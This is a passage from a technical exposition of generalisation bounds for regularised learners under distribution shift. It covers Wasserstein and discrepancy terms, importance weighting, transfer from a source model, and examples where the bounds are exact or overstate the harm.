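Going through w_P recovers the loss. Let Y = F_P(w_S) − F_P(w_P), which is at most β on average. By strong convexity, w_S is within √(2Y/λ) of w_P, so d ≤ D + √(2Y/λ). Also, F_P(w_S) − F_P(w_Q) ≤ Y − (λ/2)D². Together these give

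X ≤ Y + H W1 √(2Y/λ) + [H W1 D − (λ/2)D²]

The bracket is at most H²W1²/(2λ), so the right side is at most (√Y + H W1/√(2λ))². Averaging over samples and inserting β = 2L_w²/(λn) gives

E[X] ≤ (H W1 + 2L_w/√n)²/(2λ)

In this formula, a finite sample has the same effect on the bound as an extra shift that changes the average gradient by 2L_w/√n. In the worked example, with H = 1.5, W1 = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.45. The cruder version gives 1.17, and the linear route gives β + 2L_z W1 = 0.22.

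The bound improves a great deal if we choose λ with the shift in mind. To compare w_S with a model w of length at most B in ordinary risk, we add the penalty cost (λ/2)B². The total is smallest at

λ = (H W1 + 2L_w/√n)/B

where it equals

E[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w) ≤ B(H W1 + 2L_w/√n)

With no shift, this is the familiar 2L_wB/√n. In the worked example it is 0.19 at λ = 0.0475, compared with 0.24 from the central theorem. With H = 1.125, it is 0.15 at λ = 0.038. Accounting for the movement of the minimiser raises λ roughly fourfold, although the linear shift term gave no reason to raise it once the length of the models was capped.

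After this tuning, the bound is again linear in W1, with HB in place of 2L_z. For the logistic loss, L_z = B, so the new bound has the smaller shift term whenever H is below 2. By the sharper calculation of H, this holds for models of length up to about 5.8. Longer models can be so sensitive to a change in their input that counting two separate crossings gives the better guarantee.

### When the data supply the curvature

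Least-squares regression already has curvature if the inputs vary in every direction, and then the quadratic behaviour needs no penalty. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, prove that the model with the lowest squared loss on P has excess risk at most 4κ W2(P, Q)² on any target distribution Q. For a single output, the condition number κ is

κ = 1 + ‖w_P*‖² + (average squared residual)/(smallest average squared input in any direction)

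all measured on P. The distance here is W2 instead of W1.

A learned model can do badly on the target when the training distribution has a huge κ, even if the two distributions are close in W2. Suppose that on the target, x and y are independent coin flips between −0.05 and 0.05. The best target model is w = 0, and κ on the target is only 2. In the training data y has the same distribution, but x is 0.001 when y is positive and −0.001 when y is negative. The W2 distance between the training and target distributions is about 0.05, yet plain least squares returns w = 50. Its excess risk on the target is 6.25, where the best attainable risk is 0.0025.

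Nietert and Kuhn show that a norm penalty prevents this. With one output, their penalty is r²‖w‖², where r is an upper limit on the W2 shift, so λ = 2r² in the notation used here. In the example, r = 0.05 gives w = 0.02 and an excess risk of 10⁻⁶. They prove that this penalty achieves the best possible rate, of order κr² with κ now measured on the target, while plain risk minimisation can do arbitrarily badly. Their λ grows with the square of the shift, whereas the λ tuned above grows in proportion to it, because least squares needs the penalty only in directions where the data have almost no curvature, but the bound for general convex losses relies on it everywhere.

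### The discrepancy distance

W1 ignores which models the learner can choose. The discrepancy distance takes them into account. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define it for a loss L between two predictions as

disc(P, Q) = max |E_P L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q L(h(x), h′(x))|

where the maximum runs over all pairs of allowed models h and h′. It asks how much the average disagreement between two models can change when the inputs come from Q instead of P. Because it uses no labels, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.

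If every such disagreement changes at a rate of at most C as the input moves, disc is at most C times the W1 distance between the input distributions, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the model is h(x) = wx, the loss is squared, and every input is 0.5 under P and −0.5 under Q. Then W1 is 1. But a model's prediction at 0.5 determines its prediction at −0.5, and the disagreement (w − w′)²x² is the same at both points, so disc is zero.

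When the loss obeys the triangle inequality, the target risk of any model h is at most the sum of the lowest attainable target risk, the average disagreement on P between h and the best model for P, the discrepancy, and the average disagreement on P between the best models for P and for Q. The last term depends on target labels, which the learner usually lacks. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate in their survey contain a similar term that nobody can estimate.

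Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) distinguish three versions in *Best-Effort Adaptation*. The unlabelled version is the one above, apart from the absolute value. The labelled version is the largest rise in any allowed model's risk from P to Q, which is at most L_z W1 by the shift inequality. They prove that, up to sampling error, some allowed model's target risk exceeds its training loss by this full amount, though a learner need not return that model. The local version takes the maximum over chosen subsets of models. It suits regularised learners, whose possible outputs lie close together when the shift is small.

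### A guarantee at every point

The theorem of Mansour and colleagues for regularised learners compares two runs of the same algorithm. One run uses a sample from P. The other is hypothetical and uses a labelled sample from Q. Both minimise average loss plus λ‖h‖², without the factor of 1/2. The norm comes from a kernel, a similarity function K(x, x′) that lets a linear method fit curved functions. For ordinary linear models it is the length of w. If K(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input (this κ is unrelated to the condition number) and the loss changes at a rate of at most σ with the prediction, then at every input x and for every label y the losses of the two learned models differ by at most

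κσ √(disc/λ)

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples. With the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² used elsewhere here, the limit is κσ√(2 disc/λ).

The proof uses the Bregman divergence, the height of a convex function F above its own tangent:

B_F(h′‖h) = F(h′) − F(h) − ∇F(h)·(h′ − h)

Let h_P and h_Q be the two learned models, F_P and F_Q their objectives on the two samples, and N the squared norm. Each objective is a convex average loss plus λN. The loss part has a non-negative divergence, so dropping it gives

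λ[B_N(h_Q‖h_P) + B_N(h_P‖h_Q)] ≤ B_{F_P}(h_Q‖h_P) + B_{F_Q}(h_P‖h_Q)

The tangent to each objective is flat at its minimiser, so the right side is [F_P(h_Q) − F_P(h_P)] + [F_Q(h_P) − F_Q(h_Q)]. The penalties cancel, leaving h_Q's average loss on the P sample minus its average loss on the Q sample, plus h_P's average loss on the Q sample minus its average loss on the P sample.

The proof here assumes that the rules generating labels under P and Q agree on the training inputs, and that the target rule is an allowed model. Each average loss is then a disagreement between two allowed models, so each change is at most disc, and the right side is at most 2 disc. For the squared norm, both divergences on the left equal ‖h_P − h_Q‖², so ‖h_P − h_Q‖ ≤ √(disc/λ). Multiplying this bound by κ limits the difference in predictions, and multiplying again by σ limits the difference in losses.

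Mansour and colleagues allow any model in a vector space, which usually makes the discrepancy infinite for the squared loss. Bounding the norm of the models avoids this. The gradients may then be nonzero at the minimisers, but the two quadratic inequalities at the start of this section still hold and give the same result.

The displacement lemma starts from the same sum of two inequalities as the theorem, but it bounds the right side by HD W1, which shrinks as the models get closer. The theorem uses 2 disc, which does not shrink in this way. This gives the theorem its square root and makes its bound loose for small shifts.

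Consider squared loss with inputs between −1 and 1, labels y = x and models wx with |w| ≤ 1. If the average squared input is 0.33 in one sample and 0.34 in the other, then disc = 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. With κ = 1, σ = 4 and a penalty of (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.01, the theorem bounds the difference in loss by 11.3, although no loss here can exceed 4. The learned weights are 0.9851 and 0.9855, and the models' losses differ by less than 0.002 at any point. A bound of 0.1 would require a discrepancy of about 0.000003, but two samples of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the same range typically have a discrepancy of about 0.01.

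### When the labels disagree

Mansour and colleagues also treat the case where the two labelling rules differ. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the rules on the training inputs, and let M limit the size of predictions and labels. For squared loss, the proof picks up one extra term, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by 2κδ‖h_P − h_Q‖. In their penalty convention, the inequality becomes

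λ‖h_P − h_Q‖² ≤ disc + κδ‖h_P − h_Q‖

Solving this quadratic limits the difference in loss at every point to

(2κM/λ)(κδ + √(κ²δ² + 4λ disc))

If δ = 0, the bound reduces to the earlier theorem with σ = 4M. If disc = 0, it becomes 4κ²Mδ/λ. The bound therefore scales as 1/λ for a disagreement about labels and as 1/√λ for a change in the inputs. The displacement lemma gives the same 1/λ scaling for a change in labels.

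Another version of the bound drops the assumption that the target rule is an allowed model. It replaces δ with δ′, the sum of the best target model's root-mean-square errors on the training labels and on the target labels. Ordinary label noise then counts as shift. Suppose the two samples are identical and the best target model has an error of 0.05 on them, so that δ′ = 0.1. With κ = M = 1 and λ = 0.005 in the paper's convention, the bound on the difference in loss is 80, although the two runs return the same model and the true difference is zero.

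## What do stability bounds say when some target data are available?

The bounds so far allow for the worst effect of the shift because the learner sees only examples from P. Target data let the learner correct for the shift. With unlabelled target inputs, it can give more weight to the training examples that are typical of Q. With a few labelled target examples, it can adjust a model already trained on P. In both cases, other terms replace 2L_z W1(P, Q) in the bound.

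### Weighting the training examples

Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities, or densities, that P and Q give to an example z, and let v(z) = q(z)/p(z). An example that is three times as common under Q as under P has v = 3. Importance weighting multiplies each training loss by this ratio, so the learner minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ v(zᵢ) ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

For a fixed model w, the average weighted loss of a draw from P is

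Σ_z p(z) (q(z)/p(z)) ℓ(w, z) = Σ_z q(z) ℓ(w, z) = R_Q(w)

The weighted empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, as long as the training density p is positive wherever the target density q is. Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that P(y|x) cancels from the ratio q/p under covariate shift. The weights then depend only on the inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate them.

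The learned model w_S depends on the sample, so its weighted training loss is still too low on average. The stability proof carries over with small changes. Replace zᵢ by a fresh example z′ from P, and let w_S′ be the new model. When we add the two quadratic inequalities, only the weighted losses at zᵢ and z′ remain, so

‖w_S′ − w_S‖ ≤ L_w (v(zᵢ) + v(z′))/(λn)

The renaming argument gives the average gap between target risk and weighted training loss as the average over i of

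E[v(z′)(ℓ(w_S, z′) − ℓ(w_S′, z′))] ≤ L_w E[v(z′)‖w_S′ − w_S‖] ≤ (L_w²/(λn)) E[v(z′)v(zᵢ) + v(z′)²]

The two examples are independent and the average weight under P is 1, so the average of v(z′)v(zᵢ) is also 1. Hence

E[target risk − weighted training loss] ≤ L_w²(1 + E_P[v²])/(λn)

If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and we recover 2L_w²/(λn). Adding the penalty cost as before, and choosing the best λ for a comparison model of length B, gives

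E[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w) ≤ L_w B √(2(1 + E_P[v²])/n)

A larger mean squared weight E_P[v²] therefore affects the bound much as a smaller sample would. Suppose private mail makes up 10% of the training data and 60% of the target data, and each kind of mail has the same distribution in both. Private messages get weight 6 and professional ones 4/9, so the mean squared weight is about 3.8. With the usual n = 10,000, L_w = 1 and B = 2, the bound is 0.062, compared with 0.04 when there is no shift. If the two kinds of mail were two points at distance 1, W1 would be 0.5, and the unweighted bound would have a shift term of 2, the full range of the loss.

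Weighting also helps in the example of the illness that goes from 1% of patients to 10%. The weights are 10 for ill patients and 0.91 for healthy ones, the mean squared weight is 1.8, and the bound is 0.047, whereas the shift term was at least 0.36. These weights depend on the label, which the target data may lack. Kimura and Hino describe a method that runs an existing classifier on the target inputs and estimates the new label frequencies from how often it predicts each label and how often it confuses one label with another.

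### Where the ratio is huge or undefined

In the translation example, every input moves by 0.05. If the training inputs take finitely many values and none of the moved inputs coincides with an old one, every training example has probability zero under Q. All the weights are then zero, and the learner returns w = 0 whatever the data. Weighting fails even though W1 is only 0.05, because it can change how much each training example counts but cannot move the examples.

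For continuous inputs, the ratio may be defined everywhere but can still be useless. If the coordinate in the direction of the shift is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean squared weight is exp((0.05/s)²). This is 2.7 for s = 0.05, 55 for s = 0.025 and 518 for s = 0.02, while W1 stays at 0.05. (Normal inputs do not stay inside the unit ball, so this only illustrates the growth.) With 10,000 examples, the weighted bound is lower than the worked example's 0.24 if the mean squared weight is below 71. The threshold is 3.5 with 100 examples and about 5,200 with a million, because more data shrink the weighted bound but not the shift term.

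The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If 20 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, the mean squared weight is e⁵, or 148, even if none of them affects the label. The learner then needs about 75 times as much data for the same guarantee. To avoid this, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a short summary of the input that keeps what matters for the label, then weight by the ratio of the summaries' distributions. The new weight is the average of the old weights over all inputs with the same summary, and averaging cannot raise the mean square.

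They also find that a short summary of the input makes the ratio easier to estimate. If the functions involved have smoothness 2, an input has 20 coordinates and its summary has 2, their bound on excess risk for neural networks improves from order n^(−1/12) to n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound then takes 8 times as much data instead of 4,096. This assumes that the summary keeps everything relevant to the label. If it doesn't, their general bound has extra terms for the lost information and for any resulting difference between the labelling rules. In experiments on six data sets, their method had higher mean accuracy than the three variants that left out one or both of its two ingredients.

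### Approximate weights

A learner rarely knows v, and sometimes it is better not to use it. Suppose the learner uses some other non-negative weight function u, chosen without looking at the labelled sample. The same proof gives

E[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w) ≤ (λ/2)‖w‖² + L_w²(E_P[u]² + E_P[u²])/(λn) + D E_P|u − v|

where D is the largest difference between two allowed models' losses at one point, which is 2 in the worked example. The last term is the bias from using the wrong weights. With u = v it vanishes, and with u = 1, which means no weighting, it is twice D times the total variation distance between P and Q. Everything in between trades bias against stability.

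An unbounded density ratio can be a mild problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 under P and have density −log x under Q. The ratio grows without limit near zero, so the worst-case effect of one training example is infinite. But the mean squared weight is only 2, and the average bound at n = 10,000 is 0.049.

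A guarantee for a single training run usually relies on the worst case, so it needs a cap on the weights. If no weight exceeds V, replacing one example moves the model by at most 2L_w V/(λn). *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) extends Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability lemma to bounded weights. Capping −log x at 5 changes the weights by e⁻⁵ on average, or 0.007, which adds 0.013 to the bound. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) points out that capped weights also take fewer samples to estimate.

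Kimura and Hino describe two other compromises. One raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, and the other replaces it with q/((1 − a)p + aq), which is at most 1/a. Liu and colleagues estimate this second ratio because it is bounded, then convert it to a capped estimate of v. Their guarantee for the resulting regression requires the size of the unlabelled sample to grow as a power of the size of the labelled one.

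Weighting is sometimes unnecessary. According to *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023), the unweighted regularised learner achieves the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for kernel methods when the ratio is bounded. Jiao and colleagues cite Shimodaira's earlier point that weighting helps when no allowed model matches the true rule, but ordinary fitting is more efficient when one does. The stability bound does not capture this distinction because it makes no assumption about the true rule.

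Weights can help choose λ even if the learner trains without them. Unweighted validation on held-out data from P favours the λ that is best for P. Kimura and Hino show that weighting the held-out losses by v makes leave-one-out validation almost unbiased for the target risk.

### Distributional stability

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) generalises uniform stability to analyse how much an error in the weights changes the learned model. It considers sample selection bias, where examples come from Q but some are more likely than others to reach the training set.

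Keep the training examples fixed, and let W and W′ be two ways of distributing a total weight of 1 among them. A learner is distributionally β-stable for a distance d if, at every point z,

|ℓ(h_W, z) − ℓ(h_W′, z)| ≤ β d(W, W′)

where h_W and h_W′ are the models that it learns with the two weightings. Unlike the β of uniform stability, this β is a rate, so we have to multiply it by the size of the change in weights.

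Their theorem covers kernel methods with the penalty λ‖h‖². If the loss changes at a rate of at most σ with the prediction, and K(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input, then

β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λ)

for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. (The theorem states the condition as K(x, x) ≤ κ, but the proof needs κ².) With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and L_w = σκ, the loss therefore changes by at most L_w²/λ times the ℓ1 distance. The proof is the familiar one. After adding the two quadratic inequalities, each example's loss remains with the difference between its two weights as a factor, so the sum is at most L_w‖h_W − h_W′‖ times the ℓ1 distance.

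Ordinary stability is a special case. Removing one of m equally weighted examples spreads its weight of 1/m over the others, so the ℓ1 distance is 2/m. Replacing an example moves a weight of 1/m from one point to another, so the distance is the same, and the theorem gives the earlier bound 2L_w²/(λm).

For estimated weights, the theorem is often too pessimistic to use. When L_w = 1 and λ = 0.01, an ℓ1 error of 0.02 allows the loss to change by 2, which is its whole range. The formula with D adds only 0.04 for the same average error, because it limits only average risk, while distributional stability limits the change at every point.

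### Two ways to estimate the weights

Cortes and colleagues apply the theorem to two methods. The first groups the inputs into clusters and weights each labelled example by the number of all examples in its cluster divided by the number of labelled ones. These weights need not average 1, which only rescales λ. With N examples in total, k clusters that contain labelled examples, a smallest cluster probability of p₀ and no true or estimated weight above V, the target risks from estimated and exact weights differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

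(L_w²V²/λ) √((log 2k + log(1/δ))/(p₀N))

With a million examples, 20 clusters, p₀ = 0.02, V = 2, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.018, but the factor in front is 400, so the bound is 7.3. That value isn't informative, but the rate still is, because it shows that what matters is p₀N, the expected size of the rarest cluster.

Kernel mean matching, the second method, chooses the weights without estimating probabilities, so that the weighted average feature vector of the labelled inputs matches the average for the unlabelled ones. Its bound contains the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which is very large when two inputs nearly coincide. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the bound for clusters is better once N exceeds roughly λ_min V log k, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. For a Gaussian kernel λ_min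 is at most 1, so a modest number of unlabelled examples is enough.

They compared the methods on nine regression data sets using support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel. To create the bias, they made the probability of selecting an example depend on a random projection of its input. For each data set they tried ten projections and kept the one where exact weights helped most, so the test favours weighting. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels, and these are five of the nine results:

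| data set | no weights | exact weights | clusters | kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| cal-housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| cpu-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| housing | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.469 |

Clustered weights had a lower mean error than no weights on all nine data sets, and kernel mean matching did on five. Clustered weights also beat the exact weights on cpu-small and puma8nh. The difference on cpu-small was within one standard deviation of the result with exact weights, but on puma8nh (0.641 for clustered weights, 0.674 for exact) it was about 1.7 standard deviations. Kernel mean matching also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.280 on cpu-small.

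### Regularising toward a source model

A few labelled target examples allow a different approach, known as hypothesis transfer learning. Let w_src be a model trained on P, the source model. The learner now uses n_Q labelled examples from Q and minimises their average loss plus

(λ/2)‖w − w_src‖²

It does not need the data from P, which may be too large to store or too private to share.

The stability proof works without change, because this penalty has the same curvature as (λ/2)‖w‖² and cancels in the same way. For any fixed model w,

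E[R_Q(w_S)] ≤ R_Q(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_src‖² + 2L_w²/(λn_Q)

All the examples come from Q, so the bound has no shift term, and the shift matters only through the distance Δ between w_src and a good target model. With the best λ, the excess risk is at most 2L_wΔ/√n_Q. For 100 target examples, L_w = 1 and a best target model of length 2, learning from scratch gives a bound of 0.4. If w_src is within 0.5 of the best target model, the bound is 0.1, at λ = 0.4. Setting w = w_src makes the penalty zero, so at the same λ the learned model's average risk exceeds the source model's by at most 0.05.

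How well the source model already does on the target matters too. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, study least squares with the penalty λ‖u‖², where the vector u is a correction that the learner adds to the source model. The learned correction has a regularised objective no higher than that of u = 0, which is the source model's training loss. So, on average,

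E‖u‖² ≤ R_src/λ

where R_src is the source model's risk on Q. A good source model needs only a short correction, and removing an example then changes little. They clip the correction's predictions to the range from −C to C, and prove for λn_Q ≥ 1 that removing one example changes the loss at a fresh target point, on average, by at most

(4/(λn_Q)) (2 + 1/(λn_Q)) (min(R_src/λ, C²) + R_src)

With n_Q = 100, λ = 0.1, and labels and source predictions between −1 and 1, the limit is 0.09 for C = 2 and a source model with R_src = 0.01. Without a source model, labels of ±1 give R_src = 1 and C can be 1, so the limit is 1.7.

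This result uses hypothesis stability, which averages over samples and test points. Kuzborskij and Orabona explain that uniform stability is too strict because it depends on the largest loss at any point. A source model with a tiny average risk may still be badly wrong on a rare example. They use the result to bound the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true risk. This difference shrinks with R_src, so a learner with a good source model can tune its settings by leave-one-out even on a small sample.

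For classification the effect is easy to derive with the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1. The gradient at an example has length at most 1, and also at most the loss itself, so an example that the model already fits well exerts little pull. Replacing zᵢ by z′ therefore moves the model by at most (ℓ(w_S, zᵢ) + ℓ(w_S, z′))/(λn_Q). On average, the first loss is the training loss, which is at most R_src, and the second is the training loss plus the gap. Since the gap is at most the average movement, solving for it gives

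average gap ≤ 2R_src/(λn_Q − 1)

when λn_Q > 1. With R_src = 0.2, λ = 0.4 and n_Q = 100, this is 0.01, against 0.05 from the general bound.

### When the source model is bad

A source model that points the wrong way can do harm, which is called negative transfer. If w_src has length 2 and the best target model is its exact opposite, then Δ = 4 and the bound is 0.8, twice the bound for learning from scratch.

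Clipping limits how much a bad source model can weaken the bound of Kuzborskij and Orabona. In their example, R_src is at most 4, which happens when the source always predicts −1 for a label of 1 and 1 for a label of −1. The stability limit is then 6.7, four times the limit without a source model, but it still falls like 1/n_Q, so the learner eventually recovers. They suspect that clipping is necessary for the proof but not for the algorithm.

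*Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (Aghbalou and Staerman, 2023) extends the stability analysis to classification. The choice of loss determines how much a bad source model can weaken the bound. For the logistic loss, the stability rate is never worse than the ordinary one, because the slope is at most 1 in magnitude however wrong the source model is. The slope of the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, is equal in magnitude to the loss itself, so a confidently wrong source model makes the bound extremely large.

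Another remedy is to multiply the source model by a number b chosen on the target data, which includes learning from scratch as the case b = 0. For least squares, *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for transfer to beat learning from scratch at a given λ. Noise in the target labels affects both learners equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the simplest case, where the loss has the same curvature in every direction, transfer wins if w_src has a smaller mean squared distance to the best target model than zero does.

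Source models also contain sampling error from P. Some earlier analyses, including one based on stability, multiplied this error by a factor that grows with n_Q, so their bounds eventually diverged as target data increased. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) proves that the error is not amplified in this way for a broad family of kernel methods, so the divergence came from the earlier proofs rather than the methods themselves.

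### Choosing a route

The three routes depend on different features of the shift:

| route | target data | cost in the bound | fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | none, but a limit on W1 | 2L_z W1(P, Q) | examples move far |
| importance weights | many inputs, usually unlabelled | stability term grows with E_P[v²], plus errors in v | P misses part of Q |
| source model | a few labelled examples | (λ/2)‖w − w_src‖², and n_Q replaces n | w_src is far from every good target model |

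In the translation example, weighting is useless, but a source model may need little or no correction. In the mail example, weighting can handle a large change in proportions without any target labels, while a source model may need substantial correction. If the labelling rule changes, weights that depend only on inputs do not correct for it, so labelled target data are the safer choice.

A learner with labelled data from both distributions can also pool them. Awasthi and colleagues give each example a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and bound the target risk for every allowed model. The shift adds a term equal to the total weight on P's examples times the labelled discrepancy between the distributions. The sampling error depends on an effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 10,000 examples from P and 100 from Q, putting all the weight on the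 target examples gives an effective size of 100 and no shift term. Putting half the weight on P's examples gives an effective size of about 400 and a shift term of half the discrepancy. Weighting all examples equally gives an effective size of 10,100 and a shift term of 99% of the discrepancy. In the worked example the discrepancy is at most L_z W1 = 0.1, so the half-and-half split adds at most 0.05 to the bound.

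## When is the Wasserstein term exact, and when does it overstate the harm?

A learner with no target data cannot reweight its examples or adjust a source model, so its guarantee depends on the shift term 2L_z W1(P, Q). The target excess risk is that large in some problems, but a shift of the same size does no harm in others.

### Problems that reach the bound

The loss 1 + wz, which showed why the displacement lemma needs curvature, is also useful here. Each example is a number z, and w lies between −1 and 1. The loss changes at rate |w| as z moves, so L_z = 1. If every training example is −δ for some tiny δ > 0, and every target example is a − δ, then W1 = a.

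Without a penalty, the learner returns w = 1, because the training loss 1 − δw is lowest there. On the target this model has loss 1 + (a − δ), while the best target model, w = −1, has loss 1 − (a − δ). The excess risk is 2(a − δ), which approaches 2a = 2L_z W1 as δ shrinks. Between P and Q, the loss of w = 1 rises by a and the loss of w = −1 falls by a, so each changes by the most the Wasserstein bound allows, L_z W1. A penalty with λ ≤ δ changes nothing, since the learner still returns w = 1. The constant 2 in the central theorem therefore cannot be lowered in general.

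The quadratic bound on regularised excess, H²W1²/(2λ), is also exact in a case of this kind, where every training example is at 0, every target example is at a, and λ is at least a. The training loss is the same for every w, so the regularised minimiser is w = 0. On the target, the regularised objective is 1 + aw + (λ/2)w². Its minimum is at w = −a/λ and is a²/(2λ) lower than its value at w = 0. The bound is also a²/(2λ), because W1 = a and the gradient of the loss in w is z, which gives H = 1.

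These problems look contrived, but they also limit what any other method can guarantee. If all the training examples are at 0, the target examples could be all at a or all at −a, with W1 = a in both cases. The training data are the same, so a learner returns the same w. Its excess risk is a(1 + w) in the first case and a(1 − w) in the second. These add up to 2a, so one of them is at least a. Even a learner that knows W1 therefore cannot guarantee an excess risk below L_z W1 here.

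The regularised learner achieves this limit if λ = a and the data are unlimited. Only the mean of z affects the risk, and two distributions at Wasserstein distance a have means at most a apart. If the training mean is −δ, with δ between 0 and a, the learner returns w = δ/a. The worst target means are a − δ and −(a + δ), and both give an excess risk of a − δ²/a, which is at most a. The tuned bound in the section on the displacement lemma uses the same λ and also equals a. Strong regularisation therefore halves the worst case in this problem from 2a to the limit, a.

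### An equality that depends on direction

Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss is |1 − wz|, w is between 0 and 1, and every training example is at z = 1. They prove that for plain risk minimisation the bound with the environment gap is then an equality, whatever the target distribution. The learner returns w = 1, whose loss at z is |1 − z|, the distance from z to the training point. All the training mass is at that point, so there is only one transport plan, and its average distance is W1. The learner's target risk is therefore W1, and subtracting the lowest risk attainable on Q gives the excess risk.

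If all the target examples sit at one point, the numbers are these:

| target point | W1 = learner's target risk | lowest target risk | excess risk | 2L_z W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The points 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the training data, so W1 = 0.5 in both cases, but the excess risk differs. At 0.5 the learner's loss goes up, but no allowed model does better, so the excess risk is zero. At 1.5 the model w = 2/3 would have no loss, so all of the learner's loss is excess risk.

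Robust optimisation doesn't help in this example. For any radius r below 1, the worst-case risk is 1 − (1 − r)w, so the robust learner also returns w = 1. Robust satisficing with tolerance 0.5 returns w = 0.5, which has zero loss at z = 2. But at z = 0.5 its loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the plain learner.

### A shift that does no harm

In the worked example, where models have length at most 2 and Q is P translated by 0.05, the shift term contributes 0.2 to the bound of 0.24. Now suppose the translation is along a coordinate that was zero in every training example. For instance, a border pixel might be black in all the training images and dark grey in all the images from a new scanner.

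Setting the weight on that coordinate to zero leaves the training loss unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the learned model does not use the coordinate, whatever the training sample. Its loss on a shifted example is the same as on the original, so its risk on Q equals its risk on P.

The excess risk also depends on the best target model. On the target the new coordinate always equals 0.05, so putting weight on it adds a constant b to every prediction. Suppose that the training distribution is symmetric, meaning that (x, y) and (−x, −y) are equally likely. Then b and −b give the same risk, and because the loss is convex, b = 0 is at least as good as either. The best target model can therefore ignore the coordinate too. The target excess risk is then the same as the excess risk on P, which is at most 0.04, so the shift term of 0.2 is unnecessary. A translation of 0.5 in the same coordinate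 would raise the shift term to 2, the full range of the loss, and would still not increase the excess risk.

If the data are not symmetric, the constant may improve the best target model, but by at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. All this depends on the penalty, as with the hidden coordinates in the problem of finding a centre.

### Why the term can be too large

W1 takes the worst case over all 1-Lipschitz functions, but the central theorem needs only one function, the difference between the losses of the learned model and the best target model. In the last example, the function that attains W1 is the new coordinate, and neither model's loss depends on it. This overstatement can grow with the number of features. If a translation moves each of 100 features by 0.05, its length is 0.5 and the shift term is 2. But if each model puts all its weight on a single feature, its loss changes by at most 0.1. The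 discrepancy distance removes some of the overstatement, but it is still positive for the unused coordinate because some allowed models put weight there.

The Wasserstein term also overstates the harm because the shift inequality limits the size of a change in loss but ignores its sign. Suppose target images are clearer than training images, so every example moves 0.05 further onto the correct side of the learned model's boundary. The model's loss falls on every example, yet the proof adds 0.1 for the shift. W1 is also symmetric, even when the harm depends on the direction of the shift. In the example of Li and colleagues, training at 1 and testing at 2 gives an excess risk of 1, while training at 2 and testing at 1 gives 0.5 because the learner returns w = 0.5.

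The Wasserstein term can also overstate the harm because its constant L_z is the steepest slope of any allowed model's loss anywhere in the space. The logistic loss of a model w has slope ‖w‖/(1 + eᵐ) at margin m, which is small for examples classified correctly and confidently. If w has length 2 and an example with margin 2 moves 0.05 straight towards the boundary, its loss rises by about 0.012, whereas L_z allows for 0.1. *TRACE* (2026) replaces the global constant with a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the slopes at held-out examples. The result is more realistic but no longer a guarantee, because a shift may move examples to where the loss is steeper.

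The last cause matters most for large samples. The second crossing allows for a difference between the best target model and the best model for P, but under covariate shift the two may be the same. Suppose that, under both distributions, the probability of label +1 at input x is 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)) for some w* of length at most 2. Then w* minimises the expected logistic loss at each input, so it is the best model for any distribution of inputs.

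Let w be another allowed model and let u = w − w*. Predictions lie between −2 and 2, where the second derivative of the logistic loss is between 0.105 and 0.25. The expected loss of w at x therefore exceeds that of w* by at least 0.052(u·x)² and at most 0.125(u·x)². If s is the smallest average squared input in any direction under P, the excess risk on P is at least 0.052 s‖u‖². On Q it is at most 0.125‖u‖², since inputs have length at most 1. Dividing one by the other gives, with the constant rounded,

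R_Q(w) − R_Q(w*) ≤ (2.4/s) [R_P(w) − R_P(w*)]

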